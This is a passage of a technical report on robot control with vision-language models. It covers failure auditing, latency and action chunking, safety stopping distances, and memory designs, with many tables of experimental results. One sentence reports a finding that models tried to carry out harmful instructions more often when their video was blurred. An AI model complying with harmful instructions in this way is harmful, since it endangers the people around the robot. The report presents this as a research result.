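| Nothing fixes it | 15 | Reasoning |

Better images would have fixed 44 of the 100 sampled failures (27 + 12 + 5). With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly lie between 34% and 54%. For the 12 failures that only denser frames fixed, the range is about 7% to 20%.

The auditor now looks at the original frames for the 27 failures that only a clear view fixed. In eight of them, the cup is easy to see, so those failures probably come from the unfamiliar angle. In the other 19, the box hides the cup. A second camera could therefore help with up to 19 + 5 = 24 failures, and more frequent frames could help with up to 12 + 5 = 17. The five brief occlusions appear in both sums because either remedy would fix them.

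The 16 failures that only text fixed are a reason not to buy more cameras, because even a clear view didn't help the model with them. In their object recognition task, Dai and colleagues similarly record whether the model took an informative picture separately from whether it named the object correctly. If the picture was informative but the name was wrong, the model failed at recognition.

The threshold of eight out of ten will misclassify some failures. A model that chooses correctly half the time passes by luck in about 5% of replays, and each failure gets several replays, which raises the chance of a lucky pass. For decisions near the threshold, the auditor can run more replays or report the average improvement instead of a yes or no.

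The auditor also needs a sample of successful runs from the same tables and the same period. If the cup was partly hidden in 40 of the 100 failures and also in 40 of 100 successes, hiding may have nothing to do with the failures, even though it would look like a major cause from the failures alone.

Another reason to replay good decisions is that a new view can spoil them. Suppose the 82 bad decisions in the table came from 1,000 decisions in total. A clear view would fix 27 + 5 = 32 of them. If it also turned 3% of the 918 good decisions into bad ones, it would cause about 28 new mistakes, for a net gain of only about four good decisions. Extra frames could also spoil good decisions, since many models performed worse when they received more images.

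### What zero failures can prove

After fixing the problem, the builder runs 60 trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 5%. A robot that fails 5% of the time, independently in each trial, will get through 60 trials without a failure with probability

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

so a clean record of this length isn't especially surprising. In general, the highest failure rate p that n clean trials leave plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 30 trials, p is close to 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

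Han and colleagues report such limits. When a model never succeeded in 100 runs, they give its success rate as between 0% and 3.62%. The upper limit is slightly higher than 3 ÷ 100 because they use a two-sided interval, which would give an upper limit of about 6% for 60 trials.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks that no model passes. Each model in Sharrock and colleagues' test failed to notice the absent person in all five attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. If all 30 attempts are treated as one sample, the limit falls to about 10%. A model that completed none of the 16 jobs in Robots' Last Exam could still have a success rate of up to 17% on jobs of that kind.

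These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Sixty repeats with the same cup behind the same box mostly test that one arrangement. A better test would use 60 different tables, with the cup hidden by a different amount on each.

### Is perception or reasoning the bottleneck?

Researchers disagree about whether perception or reasoning mainly limits these robots. If perception is the main limit, better images should lead to better decisions, whereas a robot limited mainly by reasoning will still fail even with perfect information.

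Zenkri and Brock's experiment supports the reasoning explanation. Their lockbox puzzle has four movable parts, and the position of each determines which others can move. The model, o1, had to discover these rules by trying moves, with up to 20 per trial. It completed ten trials with each of three inputs: colour images, images with depth information, and the true state in text.

| Input to o1 | Final success | Steps to reach 80% success | Misread results, average per trial |
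|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 80% | 11 | 21.7% |
| Images with depth | 80% | – | 26.8% |
| True state in text | 80% | 15 | 4.9% |

Giving o1 the true state as text cut its misreadings by more than three-quarters, so perception caused most of them. But its final success rate didn't rise, and it needed 15 steps instead of 11, though that difference could be due to chance with only ten trials per input. The text contained enough information, because a simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time with it. The lack of improvement is still hard to explain if poor images were o1's main problem.

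Zenkri and Brock then tested whether mistakes in perception could help. In a text-only simulation with an older model, GPT-4o, they sometimes told the model the opposite of what its last move had done. It succeeded in 23.3% of trials with accurate reports and in about 66% when 40% of the reports were false. Success fell again at higher rates. The false reports seem to have helped by breaking up loops in which the model kept trying the same moves. Trials with more loops tended to fail, and loops were rarest at the 40% rate. Because the real arm used a different model, they present the result only as a plausible explanation.

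Models have failed other text-only tests, where a camera could not have been the cause. Han and colleagues asked models to draw a route across a fully visible text map. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash never succeeded on the two harder maps. In a written fire scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the emergency exit in only 67 of 100 runs and sent people towards important documents in 32.

The same study contains evidence that perception is a source of errors. GPT-5 solved the fully visible maps every time, but when it had to tell from five video frames which way the camera had turned, it was right only 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the other models scored between 40% and 60% and tended to answer "right" regardless of the actual direction. This task takes some reasoning too, but a model that can plan a route around obstacles should be able to tell left from right once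 it has detected the movement. GPT-5 was also using the images, since it picked the missing frame of a sequence from two candidates 92% of the time.

Such failures are hard to notice. In DriveBench (2025), a set of driving tests, models often gave plausible answers about a road scene even when their images were degraded or missing. Robocurve found in November 2026 that models tried to carry out harmful instructions more often when the video was blurred, according to ASCII.jp (2026).

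The evidence suggests that whether the camera is to blame depends on how well the model plans. Weaker planners fail even with perfect information, so better cameras will help them little. Models that plan as well as GPT-5 did on the text maps are more likely to be limited by what they see. Most of these tests used models that are now old, and perception probably causes a larger share of failures now that planning has improved. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Astra was better at planning than at spatial understanding.

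During replay, the auditor can also replace the image with a black frame to catch answers that don't depend on the camera. If the model still describes a table with two cups on it, its answer comes from the text or from what tables usually look like.

The lockbox results call for a different control, because any change to the input might break a loop, even one that adds no useful information. The auditor can replay the decision with another image taken from the same blocked position a second earlier, which shows no more of the cup than the original. If this image fixes the decision as often as the clear view does, the improvement comes from changing the input rather than from seeing more of the cup.

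## Shortening the time between seeing and acting

If a replay shows that the model decides correctly once it gets later frames, the robot has been acting on images that are too old. How much delay it can afford depends on how fast things move and how precise the robot has to be:

longest tolerable delay ≈ margin of error ÷ speed of the object

If a cup slides at 10 cm per second and the gripper has 1 cm to spare on each side, the delay can be at most about 0.1 seconds, unless the model has learned to aim ahead. The table-clearing robot's worst-case delay is 3.5 seconds, during which the same cup would travel 35 cm. If the cup stands still, the delay mostly slows the robot down.

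*ElegantVLA* (2026) speeds up a trained VLA by reusing earlier computations. On a real robot, the faster version completed more trials than the original in only two of six tasks, both of which involved picking food off a moving conveyor belt.

### Speeding up the model

The easiest change is to run the same model with faster software. *VLALagBench* reports that this cut π0.5's latency from 61 to 33 milliseconds on one graphics card and from 66 to 18 on another, with no retraining.

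Where the model runs also matters. The table shows π0.5's success in simulation at putting a bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 cm per second. The delays combine measured computing times with estimated network times, and each row uses the best chunk-scheduling method for that set-up.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server nearby, over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Computer on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
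| Shared server over 5G, at most 5 requests a second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The nearby server responded sooner than the robot's own computer because its faster graphics card saved more time than the Wi-Fi connection added. The shared server was almost as quick but could not return results often enough.

Using a smaller model takes more work, because somebody has to train it and check what it can no longer do. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) handles moving objects with a VLA of 0.4 billion parameters, against about 3 billion for π0, and uses an image encoder that produces fewer tokens. Choosing a faster planner can mean losing more ability, since GPT-6 Astra is far slower than π0.5 but completed tasks that π0.5 could not. Before switching to a smaller planner, a builder should test it on situations where the old planner decided well and count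 how many it gets wrong.

### Running less of each chunk

An image gets older while the robot works through the chunk based on it. Suppose the model takes L control steps to answer, and the robot runs H actions from each chunk and then pauses until the next one is ready. *VLALagBench* gives the average age of the image behind an action as

average age = L + (H − 1) ÷ 2 steps

At 20 steps a second, a latency of 100 milliseconds is two steps. If the robot runs five actions per chunk, the observation behind each action is on average 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds, old. If it runs two, the average age falls to 125 milliseconds, but the robot pauses for two steps after every two actions, so it stands still half the time, compared with 29% when it runs five.

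Pauses slowed π0.5's arm by 34% as it approached a moving basket with a latency of 200 milliseconds, and the arm fell behind. Stopping and starting also puts the robot in situations it has not practised, because VLAs learn from demonstrations without such pauses.

Shorter chunks also mean more joins between chunks, and two chunks may follow different plans. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over the obstacle, and the next one takes it under. Either plan would work, but switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two can send it into the obstacle. Long chunks avoid most of these joins, but a robot that runs 25 actions at 50 a second ignores new images for half a second, during which the sliding cup moves 5 cm.

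### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

A robot that doesn't compute its next actions while carrying out the current ones will pause unless its model answers within one control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable. A control step on π0.5's robots lasts 20 milliseconds. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports a total delay of 139 milliseconds on a mobile robot, including 97 for the model, 21 for the network and 11 for resizing images.

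The alternative is to start computing the next chunk before the current one runs out. On its own this removes the pauses but not the jerks. Physical Intelligence, which develops π0.5, designed real-time chunking (RTC) to remove both. Black and colleagues explain it with a chunk of 16 actions, a delay of four steps and a new chunk after every five actions:

1. The robot runs five actions of the old chunk. The software then takes a new image and starts computing a new chunk, while 11 old actions remain.
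2. The new chunk will take four steps to arrive, so the robot is certain to run the next four old actions. The software freezes them as the first four actions of the new chunk.
3. The other seven old actions overlap with the new chunk too, but the robot has not committed to them. The software pulls the new chunk towards them with a weight that falls from 0.71 for the earliest to 0.01 for the last.
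4. The final five actions have no counterpart in the old chunk, so the model generates them freely from the new image.
5. When the new chunk arrives, the robot has just finished the four frozen actions and carries on with the fifth.

The pull in step 3 works because π0.5 refines each chunk over several passes. On each pass, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old plan and multiplies each difference by its weight. It then calculates how to adjust the unfinished chunk to reduce these weighted differences. Image editors use a similar method, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a picture so that it matches the surroundings.

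Freezing four actions alone often isn't enough to keep the arm on the same route, so the gradual weights hold it to its plan for the next moment but let it change course later. RTC needs no retraining, but the extra calculation raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

The delay can be at most half the length of a chunk, because the robot needs enough old actions to run while it waits. π0.5's chunks last one second, so RTC can cover a delay of up to half a second. That is enough for most VLAs but not for the table-clearing robot's planner, which takes 1.5 seconds.

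### What happened when the researchers added delay

Black and colleagues tested RTC with π0.5 on six tasks for two-armed robots, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They ran each method ten times per task at its normal latency, and again with 100 and with 200 milliseconds added. Their main measure was throughput, the share of a task completed per minute.

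RTC's throughput stayed the same at every delay, while throughput fell steadily for the robot that paused between chunks. At both added delays, two versions of an older method, which averages overlapping chunks, made the arms shake so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

RTC also seems to have reduced mistakes. The robot using RTC finished tasks sooner than the pausing robot, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses. Its advantage was clear in the candle-lighting task, the only one that did not allow a second attempt.

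However, shirts, cables and candles stay where they are unless the robot moves them, so the test shows that the robot can move smoothly while acting on an image a third of a second old, but not that it can keep up with a moving object. The researchers also ran simulated tasks with throwing and catching, where RTC performed better under delay than the alternatives, but those tasks used small networks trained for each task instead of a VLA.

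### Later versions

RTC's extra calculation adds to the delay it is meant to hide. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, move that work into training. They give the model the first few actions of a chunk and train it to predict the rest, varying how many actions they give. On real robots, this reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, with about the same success and speed at making espresso and building boxes. In simulation, it did better than the original RTC at delays of two steps or more. The developer has to choose the range of delays before training, and these models were trained with delays of up to 200 milliseconds.

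Other successors change different parts of the process:

- *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) borrows RTC's use of earlier actions and its schedule for how strongly they guide the new chunk.
- *VLASH* (2025) plans from where the arm will be when the new chunk starts, not from where it was when the camera took the image. On LIBERO's stationary objects, π0.5 succeeded 96.8% of the time without delay, 97.1% with a delay of two steps and 94.6% with three.
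- Xie and colleagues start a new computation as soon as the last one ends and throw away actions whose time has passed. If the computation takes four steps, the robot skips the first four actions of the new chunk.
- Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, keep a queue of actions at different stages of refinement. At each control step, the network refines the whole queue once, sends the nearest action to the robot and adds a new one at the back. The next action then needs one more pass instead of ten.

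### Tests on moving objects

Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods on a real robot arm that had to return a table-tennis ball and grasp a cube from a conveyor belt. Each success figure covers 20 trials. The last column shows the median time between the software receiving an image and sending an action based on it.

| Method | Table tennis | Conveyor | Age of image |
|---|---|---|---|
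| Pause between chunks | 0% | 0% | 309 ms |
| Overlap, with no smoothing | 5% | 20% | 236 ms |
| RTC | 0% | 0% | 465 ms |
| VLASH | 25% | 90% | 244 ms |
| RAVEL | 75% | 95% | 118 ms |

RTC never succeeded, although it had coped well with extra delay on still objects. Its extra calculation left it acting on the oldest images. VLASH and simple overlap used images of about the same age, yet VLASH succeeded in 90% of conveyor trials and simple overlap in 20%. The model therefore has to plan for the moment when its actions will begin, as well as use fresh images, and table tennis required both.

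Chen and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so the methods' developers might get better results. RTC was also by far the jerkiest method in a third test, with a still tennis ball, whereas Black and colleagues had found it the smoothest. All the methods tried on the still ball succeeded in 40% to 45% of trials, which again suggests that speed matters little when nothing moves.

A simulation experiment tested the age of the images separately from how often the model received them. The robot had to grasp and place moving objects at 25 control steps a second. When the vision-language part of the model received a new image every 80 milliseconds and each image was 80 milliseconds old, the success rate was 46.9%. It fell to 31.1% when the images were 320 milliseconds old, and to 38.2% when they were still 80 milliseconds old but arrived only every 320 milliseconds. Over this range,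 using older images reduced success more than supplying them less often.

The effect also depends on the task. In *VLALagBench*, π0.5 handled simulated objects moving at 10 cm per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds lowered its success at placing a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, but its success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. The plate task allowed an error of about 3 cm, while dropping a package into a moving basket allowed 12 cm. In the basket task, the pauses caused most of the drop in success, and overlapping raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% with a delay of 200 milliseconds. Overlapping did not reliably restore success in the plate task, because the model was still acting on old images.

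Small tests on a real arm gave similar results. The delay was 267 milliseconds, and the bowl moved at 5 cm per second. The arm dropped a bag into the bowl in two of five trials when it paused between chunks, in four when it overlapped them, and in all five when it also started each new computation as soon as possible.

But updating as often as possible can lower a robot's success rate. In another simulated test, Xie and colleagues' model had to drop a can into an almost still box. With a delay of 120 milliseconds, it succeeded in 99.5% of trials when it switched chunks less often and 73.0% when it switched as often as it could. In most failures, it opened the gripper while the can was still more than 20 cm from the box. A builder should therefore test several update rates on still objects as well as moving ones.

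### A slow model for goals and a fast one for motion

A planner that needs seconds for each decision can still control a quick robot if it doesn't have to guide every movement. In a two-model design, the slow model decides what to do and a fast one computes the movements.

Kadam and Parsa describe several versions. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the vision-language part runs ten times a second and the robot receives 120 actions a second. A navigation system called AsyncVLA keeps its large model on a remote computer and puts a small network on the robot to correct the path using what the robot sees now. It tolerated network delays of up to 6 seconds, and among pedestrians it reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials. That is good for such a long delay, but the other 15% of trials ended in a collision or short of the goal.

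Bagaria and colleagues call their vision-language model only once per task. A smaller network updates the robot's estimate of its progress 10 to 20 times a second, and a controller issues 50 actions a second. The goal stays fixed after the first image unless the instruction changes or something triggers a new plan.

This works as long as the goal stays right. Suppose the table-clearing robot's planner picks an empty cup and a VLA guides the arm. If someone nudges the cup, the VLA can follow it within a fraction of a second. If a guest refills the cup, the VLA will still try to take it away, because the planner decided the cup was finished with, and that decision can be 3.5 seconds out of date. When dividing the work, a builder should list the facts each decision depends on and have the fast model or a separate detector track any that can change before the planner's next answer.

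### A detector that calls the planner

A small program can compare each camera frame with the previous one and send the planner a new image when something changes, so the planner doesn't have to wait for its next scheduled image.

If the table-clearing robot's detector checks ten frames a second, it can detect a hand within 0.1 seconds. The planner then takes 1.5 seconds to answer, so the worst-case delay falls from 3.5 to 1.6 seconds, provided the software cancels any planner call already under way. If the software lets that call finish, it may add another 1.5 seconds, for a total of 3.1.

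The detector also has to be selective. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, ten checks a second produce about six false alarms a minute, which take up 9 seconds of the planner's time. If the software cancels a call for each false alarm, it also throws away useful answers. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss small changes, so the robot should still take its regular image every 2 seconds as a backup. Simply comparing frames also fails when the camera moves, because everything in the image changes. A robot on wheels needs a detector that recognises hands or cups, or one that runs only while the robot stands still.

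The argument for this design relies more on arithmetic than on robot trials. The closest result so far comes from Osterberg and colleagues' simulated robot, which saved frames of important events to its memory but did not use them to trigger new decisions.

A language model may be able to write the detector. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes how Anthropic connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a robot dog through a laptop. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model connected to the dog's camera and laser sensor and wrote programs for several tasks, including detecting a beach ball. Five tasks took it about 12 minutes on average over three trials. It chose an outdated detection algorithm but got it to work.

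The experiment therefore shows a language model writing detection code that can run without the model. Ilie and colleagues give no frame rate, so it is unknown whether the code keeps up with the camera. Claude could detect the ball and get the dog behind it, but it controlled the pushes poorly and never brought the ball back. People steering the dog by hand brought the ball back by watching where it went after each push and correcting the next one. A researcher with more experience in robotics later wrote a program that fetched the ball on its own.

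A builder can test a generated detector on recorded video before relying on it. To keep up with 30 frames a second, the detector must process each frame within 33 milliseconds. The recording should include the robot's real lighting and movements, and the builder should measure the detector's speed and count its missed objects and false alarms.

### Turning delay into a distance

When the moving thing is a person, the delay determines how far away the robot has to notice them. ISO 13855, an international standard on where to place safety sensors around machines, uses the formula

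S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them. A revised edition appeared in 2024, so builders should take the exact terms and values from that text.

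Suppose the table-clearing robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop. If it relies on its planner to notice people, the worst case is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.0 seconds. If a laser scanner triggers the stop within 0.1 seconds, the total is 0.6 seconds. Leaving out C, the distances are:

| What triggers the stop | T | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, with an image every 2 seconds | 4.0 s | 6.4 m |
| Laser scanner | 0.6 s | 0.96 m |

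Few dining rooms have 6.4 metres of free space around a table. The detector from the previous example would help, but the total would still be 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 seconds and the distance 3.4 metres.

The formula can also give the longest delay a site allows. If people can appear 2 metres from the robot, T can be at most 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 seconds, which is less than the planner's answer time alone. These figures assume only the person moves. If the robot is driving towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, it can cover up to another 2 metres in 4.0 seconds, or 0.3 metres in 0.6 seconds.

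### Why the stop should not wait for the model

A safety calculation needs a worst-case time, but a language model's response time varies too much to provide one. In a quarter of Du and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed more than 46.8 seconds per decision, long enough for a person to walk 75 metres. A slow network can add to the delay, and if the connection breaks, no answer arrives.

The planner can also miss the person. They may cross between two frames, or appear in a frame that the model misreads.

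The protective stop should therefore use a separate sensor connected directly to the circuit that stops the motors. It should stop the robot when something enters the protected area or the sensor fails, and the planner should not be able to override it. The robot arms in Black and colleagues' experiment had a similarly independent stop, though it responded to violent motion rather than to people. It halted the arms while the model was still sending commands.

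A separate sensor has blind spots too. A laser scanner near the floor detects a person's legs but not a seated person's hand reaching over the table. The robot's arm needs another safeguard for that case, such as a limit on its force and speed or a sensor that covers the tabletop.

The time T should be measured on the finished robot. An auditor can push a test object into the protected area while the robot moves at full speed with its heaviest load, and film the robot to time its stop. After many trials, the auditor should use the longest time plus a margin, because a distance based on the average would be too short in about half of all stops.

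## Giving the robot a memory of earlier frames

A robot needs a memory to keep track of what it has already done, such as checking behind a box, because the latest image of the table doesn't show this, even if a faster loop makes that image more recent. The builder has to decide what to store, in what form, and how the model retrieves it.

### Four kinds of memory

The simplest design keeps every frame sampled within a recent window of fixed length and gives the model all of them at each decision. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) give their VLA up to 60 seconds of video at two frames a second, with written timestamps. The model first writes a sentence describing its current sub-task. The part that generates motion then works from the network's internal representation of that sentence, so it does not process the old frames itself.

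Another design keeps only keyframes, the earlier images that show something the robot will need later. In *Long-Context Robot Imitation Learning by Focusing on Key History Frames*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask Gemini 3 Pro once a second whether a chosen event, such as a successful grasp, is visible. The software saves a frame only when the answer changes from no to yes, so several yes answers in a row produce one keyframe. A separate, smaller network receives the keyframes with the current images and controls the arm.

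A learned state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the network updates at every step. *μVLA* (2026) adds 64 memory tokens to the input of OpenVLA-OFT. The network reads them together with the current image, and its output at those 64 positions becomes the memory for the next step. Training determines what the numbers represent, so an auditor can't tell what they mean.

The last design keeps a record in words, or as a graph that links objects to places and to each other. SimpleARM, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, works in three stages:

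1. Before the task starts, a language model reads the instruction and lists what to track, such as which container covers which object, how many repetitions the robot has finished, or the order of a route.
2. During the task, perception software fills in and updates these entries.
3. When the next step depends on an entry, the software looks it up. If the entry refers to an object, the software finds that object in the current image before the robot acts.

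### What ten minutes of memory cost

The table-clearing robot's model receives one image every 2 seconds, so ten minutes of work produce 300 images. Assuming 250 tokens per image, that is 75,000 tokens. The other rows in the table below assume 12 keyframes, a learned state as large as μVLA's, and 40 written entries of 15 tokens each.

| What the robot keeps | After ten minutes | Tokens per decision |
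|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 300 images | 75,000 |
| The last 60 seconds | 30 images | 7,500 |
| Keyframes | 12 images | 3,000 |
| Text record | 40 entries | 600 |
| Learned state | 64 tokens | 64 |

Many current models could take in all 300 images. SimpleMemVLA's base model accepts 262,000 tokens and encodes video compactly, so a minute of history at 120 frames takes only about 5,600 tokens.

Reprocessing the tokens on every call is a bigger problem than fitting them in the context window. If the software sends the whole history with every call, the 300 calls process 250 + 500 + … + 75,000 tokens, or 11.3 million in total. If it saves the model's intermediate results for old frames, each call processes only the new frame, and the total is 75,000.

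SimpleMemVLA saves these results and prepares the shared history while the robot is still moving. With 60 seconds of history, this cut the time per decision from 1.02 to 0.68 seconds, close to the 0.65 seconds the same model needs for a single frame. With an artificial 45-minute history, the time fell from 32.1 to 1.18 seconds.

Saved results stay valid only if the earlier part of the input stays the same. A label such as "4 seconds ago" changes with every new frame, so it is better to label images with the time since the task began, as an experimental version of SimpleMemVLA does.

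### Keyframes and text on real robots

Mark and colleagues tested keyframes on a two-armed robot with four tasks that need memory. In one, the robot had to search six drawers for a key. In another, it had to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. They compared keyframes against three alternatives: no memory, evenly spaced past frames, and an earlier method that also trains the network to predict its own past actions.

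| Task | No memory | Evenly spaced frames | Frames, with past actions predicted | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swapping a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of 70% is relative. In absolute terms, keyframes beat the best alternative by about 22 percentage points. The lead on the puzzle is only 4 points, and the drawer figures are multiples of one ninth, which suggests few trials.

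Without memory, the robot kept opening and closing the same drawer, or pressed the button after one handful. Giving it evenly spaced earlier frames worked no better on average than no memory.

MemER, a system by Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, also saves keyframes but splits the work between two models. A vision-language model uses the keyframes to write an instruction for the next sub-task, and a VLA without memory carries it out. Osterberg and colleagues compared it with UniMem, in which a single VLA has both keyframes and text. When a small classifier inside UniMem detects an event from a fixed list, the software saves the image and adds a phrase such as "grabbed spoon" to the instruction. UniMem keeps images of only the last few events, while the text keeps growing.

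The table shows success on a real robot arm, with 15 trials per figure. The robot had to measure a hammer with a tape measure, put three scoops of beans into a bowl, wipe the spot where a bottle had stood, and pour beans into whichever of eight cups a person had tapped.

| Task | No memory | Text only | Keyframes only | UniMem (both) | MemER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure hammer | 13% | 53% | 53% | 87% | 87% |
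| Three scoops | 0% | 27% | 20% | 93% | 67% |
| Wipe the bottle's spot | 0% | 0% | 47% | 80% | 13% |
| Pour into tapped cup | 7% | 7% | 27% | 60% | 7% |

MemER did well when a short instruction could contain everything the VLA needed. For wiping the table, its instructions could give the position as left, right or centre, which is too vague for a spot on a table 80 cm wide. In the scooping task, its planner sometimes told the robot to put the spoon away after two scoops, and by the time the planner corrected itself, the arm could no longer recover. UniMem's developers ran this comparison and adapted MemER to their robot themselves, so MemER's own developers might have got better results with it.

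In UniMem's simulated tests, text memory worked better for counting and image memory worked better for remembering locations. When the robot had to lift a box exactly three times, it succeeded 93% of the time with text alone and 23% with keyframes alone, because it kept too few images to count from. When it had to remember which of four plates a box came from, it succeeded 96% of the time with keyframes. With text alone it managed 20%, roughly what guessing would give, because an entry such as "grabbed box" doesn't record where the box was.

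UniMem succeeded 93.4% of the time on average across five simulated tasks, compared with 68.2% for a version of π0.5 that received a frame from every 6 seconds. But UniMem reached only 72.6% with keyframes and no text, so most of its lead came from the text. Choosing frames by event may therefore matter less than the full lead suggests, which would fit the captioning tests in which no selection method beat even spacing.

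### What a learned state can hold

*μVLA* is the cleanest test of a learned state because it adds nothing else to the model. It uses MIKASA-Robo, a set of simulated tasks in which, for example, the robot briefly sees a coloured cube and later has to pick out the same colour. On the five training tasks, average success rose from 42% for the standard OpenVLA-OFT to 84% with the learned state. Part of the rise came from training on whole episodes in order, which raised success to 48% without any memory. The table uses this 48% model as its baseline and also includes a version that has no learned state but always receives the first image of the episode.

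| Tasks | No memory | Learned state | No learned state, but first image kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 training tasks | 48% | 84% | 85% |
| 11 new tasks needing the same kinds of memory | 7% | 23% | 24% |
| 7 new tasks needing other kinds | 7% | 16% | 19% |

Keeping one well-chosen image worked as well as the learned state, because in many of these tasks the clue is in the first image. Builders rarely know in advance which image a real robot will need, but they should still test a single saved image as a comparison before training a more complicated memory.

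The learned state was also fragile. The model had trained with delays of up to 5 steps between seeing the colour and needing it. It succeeded in 93% of trials with a delay of 3 steps, but by 20 steps it had lost about three-quarters of its recall. When the model ran two or more actions per image, success collapsed on the tasks that required recalling a clue, because the memory updated less often than in training. Executing more of each chunk before taking a new image, to make the motion smoother, could therefore break the robot's memory.

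Bagaria and colleagues train their learned state, which they call a belief, for a more specific purpose. It consists of 256 numbers, which the network updates using their previous values, the last five frames, and the arm's recent actions and sensor readings. During training, the network has to predict what the robot will observe next and infer which action led from one belief to the next. The numbers should therefore capture how the robot's actions change the scene, although they are not explicit probabilities like those in Bayes' rule.

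They removed parts of the system one at a time on the task of putting away two objects:

| Version | Success in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| No belief | 32.5% |
| Basic belief | 57.5% |
| Plus a random component for several possible futures | 62.5% |
| Plus better prediction targets in training | 77.5% |

The paper credits the belief with the whole rise from 32.5% to 77.5%. Having any belief accounts for 25 of those 45 points, and the rest comes from how the researchers trained it. The rise includes a 5-point step, which is only two extra successes in 40 trials and could be chance. The experiment compares robots that have a belief with robots that have no memory, so it doesn't show whether keyframes or a text record would have done as well. The belief has a clearer advantage in storage, since it stayed the same size, while going from one frame to eight increased the memory use of the VLA GR00T-N1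 about sevenfold.

*Remember what you did?* (2026) builds a learned state around the robot's own actions. A small network first learns to reconstruct the overall shape of everything the arm has done so far. The software then replaces the network's state with the nearest of 128 learned codes and passes only that code to the diffusion policy that generates motion. Like π0.5, this policy refines noise into actions, but it contains no language model. The table shows success in simulated tasks that involve pushing T-shaped blocks, with 50 trials per figure.

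| Task | What the current image leaves out | No memory | Action memory | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to a goal | Nothing | 94% | 98% | 4 |
| Swap two blocks | Where each block started | 74% | 94% | 20 |
| Find the track with low friction | Which tracks have failed | 62% | 90% | 28 |
| Visit three goals once each | Which goals are done | 56% | 94% | 38 |
| Swap two blocks, starting places shuffled | Where each block started in this run | 48% | 92% | 44 |

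The paper concludes that memory helps more when the image hides more. It doesn't measure hiding numerically, so the ranking is partly a judgement, but the two swap tasks are a useful comparison. Shuffling the starting places made the task harder to do without memory, and the gain from memory more than doubled. More training data didn't make up for missing memory. In the three-goal task, going from 80 to 320 demonstrations raised success from 42% to 94% with memory, while the policy without memory fluctuated between 26% and 56%.

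A real arm with action memory succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on each of three tasks, while the four other models never succeeded. The fourth task was to find the one hole of three that accepted a peg. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with action memory and 5 of 15 with the best alternative, which is the rate expected if a robot guessed once and couldn't remember which holes it had tried.

### Comparing designs on RoboMME

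These experiments use different tasks and robots, so their scores aren't comparable. RoboMME, which Dai, Fu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, gives several memories the same 16 simulated tasks, in four groups. Counting tasks ask for a number of repetitions, permanence tasks involve objects that go out of sight, reference tasks depend on an object picked out earlier, and imitation tasks require repeating a demonstration. Yin and colleagues report these results:

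| Memory | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0.5) | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Learned state, one of the best versions | 36.1% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 9.7% | 22.3% |
| Text with object positions, written by a Qwen model | 38.0% | 39.3% | 31.6% | 21.9% | 32.7% |
| Keyframes (MemER) | 48.8% | 53.2% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 42.4% |
| Sampled frames, best version | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
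| Text with object positions, from the true state | 83.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 64.0% | 84.1% |
| Window of frames (SimpleMemVLA) | 91.5% | 96.0% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 88.3% |
| People | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

Among the designs before SimpleMemVLA, sampled frames worked best for counting and imitation, while MemER worked best when objects went out of sight.

The two text rows use the same kind of record, which reached 84.1% when the simulator supplied correct information and 32.7% when a vision-language model had to produce it from images. The format can therefore hold most of what these tasks need, and the main difficulty is filling it in correctly. SimpleARM supports this, since its structured record reached an average of 67.2% with more careful perception and no further training.

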